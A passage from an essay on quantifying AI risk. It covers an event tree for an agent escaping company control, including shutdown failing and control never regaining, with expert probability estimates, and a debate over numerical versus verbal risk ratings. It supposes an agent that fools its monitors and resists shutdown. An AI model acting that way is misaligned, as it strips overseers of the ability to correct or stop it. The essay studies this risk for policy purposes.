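| The effects reach systems outside the company | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 15 | A few real incidents, mostly in hacking tests |
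| Staff cannot shut the agent down within a week | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 15,000 | Laboratory tests of ability, and opinion about intent |
| Nobody ever regains control | 0.005 | 1 in 20 million | 600,000 | Opinion alone |

The experts' 90% ranges extend above and below the median by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3 for the first three steps, respectively, and by a factor of 100 for each of the last two. The calculation treats the steps as independent and their distributions as bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with no probability above 1.

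The experts have much less evidence for the fourth step than for the first three. A company could check the estimates for the early steps within a year and improve them. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the fourth step looks just as precise, but its mean is about 1 in 3,000. Three-quarters of that mean comes from the 5% of the experts' distribution in which the fourth step has more than a 1 in 10 chance of happening. The result therefore depends mostly on how much probability the experts give to a possibility for which they have very little evidence.

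The table also understates the probability of severe outcomes, because an agent that can fool the monitors is probably better at resisting a shutdown. More seed questions about monitoring would not correct this, because they would mostly test judgements about incidents that people can stop.

### A disciplined number or false authority

Supporters of quantification reply that a company that releases a model has already judged the risk to be low enough, whether or not it writes down a figure. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction of a tenfold increase, so forecasters learn less from it. Numbers also allow comparison with other industries, such as aviation, where US rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

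Verbal ratings of AI risk have the same drawbacks as those at Montserrat. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). On the medical scale used at Montserrat, that change would mean roughly a tenfold increase, but readers can't tell from Anthropic's words alone whether the risk rose by a tenth or a hundredfold.

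Critics of quantification fear that people who see a number will overlook how little anyone knows. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that they can't easily put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. An official who reads "1 in 20 million" may forget that the range spans a factor of 600,000. A company could also adjust a few untestable inputs until the result fell below a legal limit, and nobody could detect this from the outcome.

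Touzet and colleagues support quantification but do not want regulators to rely on it alone. In the five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, safety rules combine probabilities with guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They concede that nobody can yet give such guarantees for current AI systems because their workings are too opaque.

Numerical estimates are well justified where events will test them. Companies could publish probabilities, with ranges, for the first three steps of a tree like this one and report a year later what happened. For the last two steps, the critics are right to object to a single pooled figure. It would be more honest to publish each expert's estimate and reasons, so that readers could see that one expert says 20%, another says 0.12%, and no test yet shows which estimate to believe.
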